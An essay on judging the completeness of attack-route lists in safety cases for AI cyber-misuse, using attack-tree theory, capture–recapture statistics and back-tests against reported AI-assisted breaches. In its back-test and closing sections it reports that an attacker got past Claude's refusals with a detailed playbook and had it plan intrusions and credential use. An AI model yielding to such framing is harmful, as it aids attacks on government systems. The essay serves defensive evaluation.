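An analyst who updated the tactic from the phishing result alone would report that the safeguard had removed five sixths of the risk, when it had removed one sixth. Uplift can be misjudged in the same way. If AI improved a third method from 5% to 60%, the figure for Initial Access would stay at 60%, and the improvement would show only after somebody blocked phishing.

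A careful expert might allow for all this when choosing the number, and DHS said the same about its own experts. But here too, a reader who sees only "60%" can't tell which methods the expert had in mind or what would happen if one of them stopped working. Attackers can also switch to a different kind of attack. If ransomware became less profitable, some of the criminals would probably switch to an attack covered by one of the other eight models, and somebody would have to revise that model's number of attackers by hand.

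An analyst can combine the two approaches quite easily by keeping the coarse model and asking each expert to name the two best techniques for a tactic, with a probability for each. For ATT&CK's 15 tactics, this takes 30 probabilities from each expert instead of 15. The analyst can then see how far a tactic's probability would fall if the better technique stopped working, and evaluators can check whether anyone has tested the second technique.

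## How to judge whether the list of routes is complete enough

A single missing route can undermine an inability argument. The payment tree had five routes until somebody searched a catalogue and found two more, and nothing about the original tree suggested it was incomplete.

### A proof needs a model of the system

Researchers can prove that an attack tree is complete, but only if somebody has already described the whole system. In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy describe a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A path is a sequence of states linked by these moves. Each node's label gives starting and end states, and these determine which paths achieve the node's goal.

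In one example, an attacker outside a building wants to reach a safe in the second room without a camera detecting him. He can climb in through a window if it is open, or go through two locked doors and switch off the camera on the way.

To check a node, they compare the paths that achieve its goal with the paths its children describe. They first require the tree to be admissible, which rules out nodes that no path can achieve. They then define four properties:

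| Property | What must be true | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | At least one path achieves the goal in a way the children describe | The minimum for a sensible tree |
| Under-Match | Every path the children describe achieves the goal | Finding real attacks |
| Over-Match | The children describe every path that achieves the goal | Designing defences |
| Match | Under-Match and Over-Match both hold | Both |

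An inability argument needs Over-Match at every node, meaning that the children cover every path to the parent's goal, because nobody will have tested the paths they leave out. A tree without Under-Match contains false routes, which waste testers' time but don't cause them to miss a real one.

The paper also shows how one extra entrance can make a tree incomplete. In the original model, the window and the doors are the only ways into the second room, so the top of the tree has the Match property. The paper then adds a roof window and limits both branches of the tree to cases where that window is closed. An attacker who enters through the roof window achieves the goal by a path in neither branch, so Over-Match fails.

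Suppose the real building has always had a roof window that the analyst forgot to put in the model. The check would still show a perfect match, because it compares the tree with the model, not with the building. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018) presents computer-checked proofs about attack trees, but those proofs also concern attacks within a formal model.

Evaluators of AI misuse rarely have such a model. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy assume that one exists, and in 2017 their tool for producing models could handle only locations and the connections between them. A model for the payment fraud would have to include the habits of the accounts staff, the bank's checks and what criminals sell, and anyone who tried to write it would probably leave something out.

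Reviewers can use Over-Match even without a formal model. Instead of just asking "how else?", they can ask at each node for a way to achieve the goal that uses none of the children.

### Compare lists from two teams

If nobody can prove that the list is complete, it may still be possible to estimate how much is missing. Suppose one team lists 24 routes to a harm and another team, working separately, lists 20. If 12 routes appear on both lists, the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different routes.

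The first team found 12 of the second team's 20 routes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the routes that exist, then its 24 routes are 60% of the total:

total = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

About 8 routes are therefore missing from both lists. This calculation uses the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, the simplest form of capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, then counting how many in the next catch are already marked. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI tools, credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

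The estimate is rough. With 10 routes in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 48 routes, with about 14 missing. With 14 in common, about 4 would be missing. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspections.

A more serious problem is that the estimate will usually be too low. The calculation assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent and that every route is equally easy to find. But people with the same training tend to think of the same routes, and people who search the same catalogue will find the same entries. Suppose there are really 60 routes, of which 20 are obvious and 40 are obscure:

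| | Routes | Chance that a team lists each one | Average number on each list | Average number on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 90% | 18 | 16.2 |
| Obscure | 40 | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **22** | **16.6** |

The estimate is 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29 routes. Together the teams have found about 27, so they would conclude that only 2 are missing, when about 33 are.

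Statisticians have models that allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture–recapture models into four types, according to whether they allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find and in how skilled testers are. But no model can count routes that neither team would ever think of. A low estimate of missed routes is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete, though a high one is a good reason to keep looking.

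Teams with very different backgrounds cause the opposite problem. If fraud investigators wrote one list and programmers wrote the other, they might have only 2 routes in common, and the estimate would be 24 × 20 / 2 = 240. Such teams may still produce the better combined list. *Context Engineering* describes two AI tools checking a document for false citations and arithmetic errors. The tool that wrote the document found almost none of the errors, and the other found almost all of them. If their findings don't overlap, evaluators can't calculate an estimate, even though the two tools together missed very little. Evaluators should choose dissimilar teams, since finding more routes is more useful than estimating how many they have missed.

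Before counting the overlap, somebody has to match routes that have the same steps under different names, or the overlap will look too small. Teams also tend to miss routes in groups. A team that never thinks of diverting a genuine payment will miss R3, R4, R6 and R7. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with steps instead of routes.

### Count the routes that only one person found

With more than two people, a related method uses the rarest discoveries. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest use it to estimate how many species they haven't seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. The method then estimates how many paths through the program's code the fuzzer hasn't reached.

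His main hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species is in the species that have turned up only once or twice. Write n for the number of samples, f₁ for the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ for the number seen exactly twice. Two estimates follow:

- **Good–Turing:** the chance that the next sample is a new species is about f₁ / n.
- **Chao1:** the number of species still missing is about (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂).

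Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had turned up exactly once and 70 exactly twice. From these counts, the chance that the next input would find a new path was estimated at about 7 in a million, and the number of paths still missing at about 1,430, for a total of about 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was too high by nearly a fifth.

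The same arithmetic works when ten experts each write down the routes they can think of. Suppose their lists have 90 entries in all, covering 32 different routes, and that 9 of those routes were named by only one expert and 6 by exactly two. The chance that another entry would be new is about 9/90, or 10%. Böhme uses a separate model when a sample can contain several species, and in that model n is the number of samples. Here each expert's list is a sample and each route is a species, so n is 10, and the number of missing routes is about 9/10 × 9² / (2 × 6), or 6.

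This estimate is even rougher than Böhme's, because ten experts provide far less data than millions of inputs. The samples should also be independent. Böhme's were not, because his fuzzer built new inputs from earlier ones that had found something, but he reports that the estimates were still reasonably good. Experts' lists are not independent either if the experts talk to each other before writing them, and nobody has shown that the method still works in that case.

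Böhme also warns that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. The estimate for a list of routes likewise holds only for routes these ten people can imagine. If all ten work in computer security, it is of little use for judging whether the list is missing ways to bribe a clerk.

### Test the list against a real attack

Real attackers don't have the same blind spots as the evaluators. In a back-test, evaluators take a past attack and check whether the tree and the tests that existed beforehand would have covered its steps.

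The AI-assisted breach of Mexican government bodies, which MITRE added to ATT&CK as a campaign in version 20, is a useful case. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), a single operator compromised nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, and ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* reports at least ten agencies. These disagreements matter for measuring uplift, because one person who does the work of a group has had more help from AI, but they don't affect which tactics the attack involved.

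According to VentureBeat, Claude produced thousands of reports that listed which internal systems the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. When Claude got stuck, the attackers asked ChatGPT about moving between systems.

As an example of an evaluation from before the breach, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, proposed two sets of hacking challenges. One was about discovering vulnerabilities and the other about exploiting them. A rough comparison with the breach looks like this:

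| Step of the breach | ATT&CK tactic | In the two sets? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit vulnerabilities to get in | Initial Access | Yes |
| Choose the next internal system | Discovery | No |
| Work out which credentials to use | Credential Access | No |
| Move between systems | Lateral Movement | No |
| Take the data out | Exfiltration | No |
| Delete logs (Claude objected to this request) | Defense Impairment | No |

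Goemans and colleagues offered the two sets only as an illustration, so one out of six is not a fair score for their paper. Other designs from before the breach would fill some of the gaps. Google DeepMind's 50 challenges included reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and Gekker and colleagues had described a test of lateral movement. But the attackers used two AI systems, and these designs all assess one at a time.

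A back-test is fair only if the evaluators use the tree, tests and catalogue as they stood before the attack. Version 20 of ATT&CK already includes the Mexican campaign, so it would be unfair to back-test a tree based on that version against that campaign. The evaluators should also count steps that were missing from the tree separately from steps that were on it but had no test. A missing step is a reason to doubt the whole list, but the team may have left a listed step untested only because it had other priorities.

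Some of this comparison can be automated. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists, in machine-readable form, the techniques GTG-1002 used in its earlier espionage campaign, such as searching a victim's databases for accounts with high privileges. A program could compare this list with the technique columns of a coverage matrix.

One successful back-test is weak evidence, because attackers can choose a different route next time. Back-tests also use only attacks that somebody detected. Choosing varied cases helps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign against Brazilian financial firms in which attackers probably got in with a phishing email about a job application. A set of purely technical challenges would miss that step. VentureBeat describes another group that got in by phoning help desks and persuading staff to reset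 passwords. The payment tree covers this under S4, obtaining a login by deception, but a role-play in which the model deceives only accounts staff would not have tested the help-desk method.

### Write down what the list leaves out

Every evaluator leaves some routes out on purpose, and a reader can't tell these from routes the evaluator forgot. An explicit "other" branch solves this. For the payment tree, it could contain:

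| Left out | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Generic fake invoices sent to thousands of firms | Staff here would notice wrong names | A similar firm pays one |
| Hidden instructions in an invoice | People, not AI agents, approve payments | The firm starts using an agent |
| Devices or Wi-Fi access at the premises | The fraudster works remotely | The threat model adds a local attacker |
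| Tampering with the firm's software before delivery | Too much work for one payment | AI makes it much easier |
| Routes nobody has thought of | Unknown | Fraud reports describe one |

The last row makes the tree complete by definition, but it doesn't make anyone safer. Goemans and colleagues similarly divide cyberattacks into "conventional" and "novel", which covers every attack because "novel" means any attack that isn't conventional. The developer can test the model on conventional attacks. For novel ones, the template calls for evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise its safety argument if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly.

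According to the paper, this has two weaknesses. The harm could happen before anyone notices it, particularly if the developer has released the model openly and cannot withdraw it. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

An "other" branch also changes an inability argument. If it sits beside the three ways of getting the firm to pay, a model that cannot do S8, moving the money out, is still blocked on every route. But the blocking set {S1, S6, S7} is no longer enough, because a model that fails all three steps might still help with something in the "other" branch. The justified conclusion is that the model cannot complete any *known* route, and that somebody is watching for others.

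### Where completeness enters a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues' template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to test. They call the ways an argument might fail "defeaters".

For conventional attacks, the template lists several risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer justifies its choice of risk models in a claim labelled C3.x. The whole argument depends on this claim, because even excellent tests of the listed risk models provide no information about a missing one.

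The template supports C3.x with risk modelling by authoritative outside bodies or an outside check of the developer's own work. Its defeater is that governments may keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons, and the template suggests working with national cybersecurity authorities.

They also suggest that developers evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models. They argue that an AI system that can't help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern for other attacks. This reasoning works if attacks differ mainly in difficulty, but a model could fail at simple hacking and still write messages that deceive a clerk. There may be no single easiest attack, so developers should look for the easiest route of each kind.

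A reviewer of C3.x should ask for:

- the list of routes, with its date and the catalogue versions behind it
- the names and backgrounds of the people who made it, and whether they worked separately
- the raw counts behind any estimate of missing routes, including the overlap
- a back-test on an incident that the reviewer chooses
- the "other" branch, with the name of whoever is responsible for monitoring it

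If a developer can't provide the overlap because only one team made a list, the reviewer can ask a second team to spend a day making its own list. This would probably be more useful than another round of comments on the first list.

Goemans and colleagues say they don't know how to establish completeness, and call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for such safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar inability argument, warns that its sketch might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

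Cyber inability claims have become much harder to defend since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments for their systems. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, according to VentureBeat. The breach in Mexico followed within weeks, and by May 2026 AISI had seen two models complete its simulated 32-step attack.

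The criminal cases don't prove uplift by themselves, because a skilled group might have managed without AI. Unit 42's account of another campaign in Mexico, from April 2026, is stronger evidence. The attackers repeatedly failed to extract sensitive data, and Unit 42 concluded that they relied on language models to write the scripts that worked around the problem. But that conclusion is still an inference from the scripts and from a chat interface on the attackers' server.

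Developers can no longer credibly make the general claim that a leading model cannot help with cyberattacks. They may still be able to defend narrower claims about a small model or one rare skill. Otherwise they have to rely on safeguards, which also require a complete list of routes. In the Mexican case, Claude initially refused to help, but the attacker got past the refusals by giving it a detailed playbook.

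### Publish the categories and show reviewers the rest

Outsiders can find missing routes only if they can see the list, but a list that also shows which routes nobody has tested might help an attacker. The risk depends mostly on the level of detail. A fraudster would learn little from the payment tree that he couldn't find in a public catalogue, but a tested procedure for each step would give him working instructions.

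Secrecy can also lead outsiders to dispute a claim. Check Point Research notes that Anthropic's disclosure of the GTG-1002 campaign contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others recognise an attack, and that independent researchers disputed it for this reason. A developer that publishes only the sentence "we tested all credible routes" can expect the same reaction.

The compromise suggested earlier for biology, in which vetted reviewers see everything and the public sees only counts by category, works here too. With the two additions from the catalogue, the public summary for the payment tree would be:

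| Category | Known routes | Routes with every step tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive an employee | 2 | 1 |
| Divert a genuine payment | 4 | 0 |
| Recruit an insider | 1 | 0 |

Beside these figures, the developer should state the lowest grade of test it counted. For a more dangerous harm, it might have to merge categories or withhold their names.

The reviewers should publish their own statement of how much time they had, how many routes they added and how many of those the developer then tested. They should be free to publish it even if the developer disagrees, since readers have no other way to check the hidden part. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full list, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. After the next real attack, the reviewers could run a back-test and use the hash to confirm that nobody had added the attacker's route afterwards.
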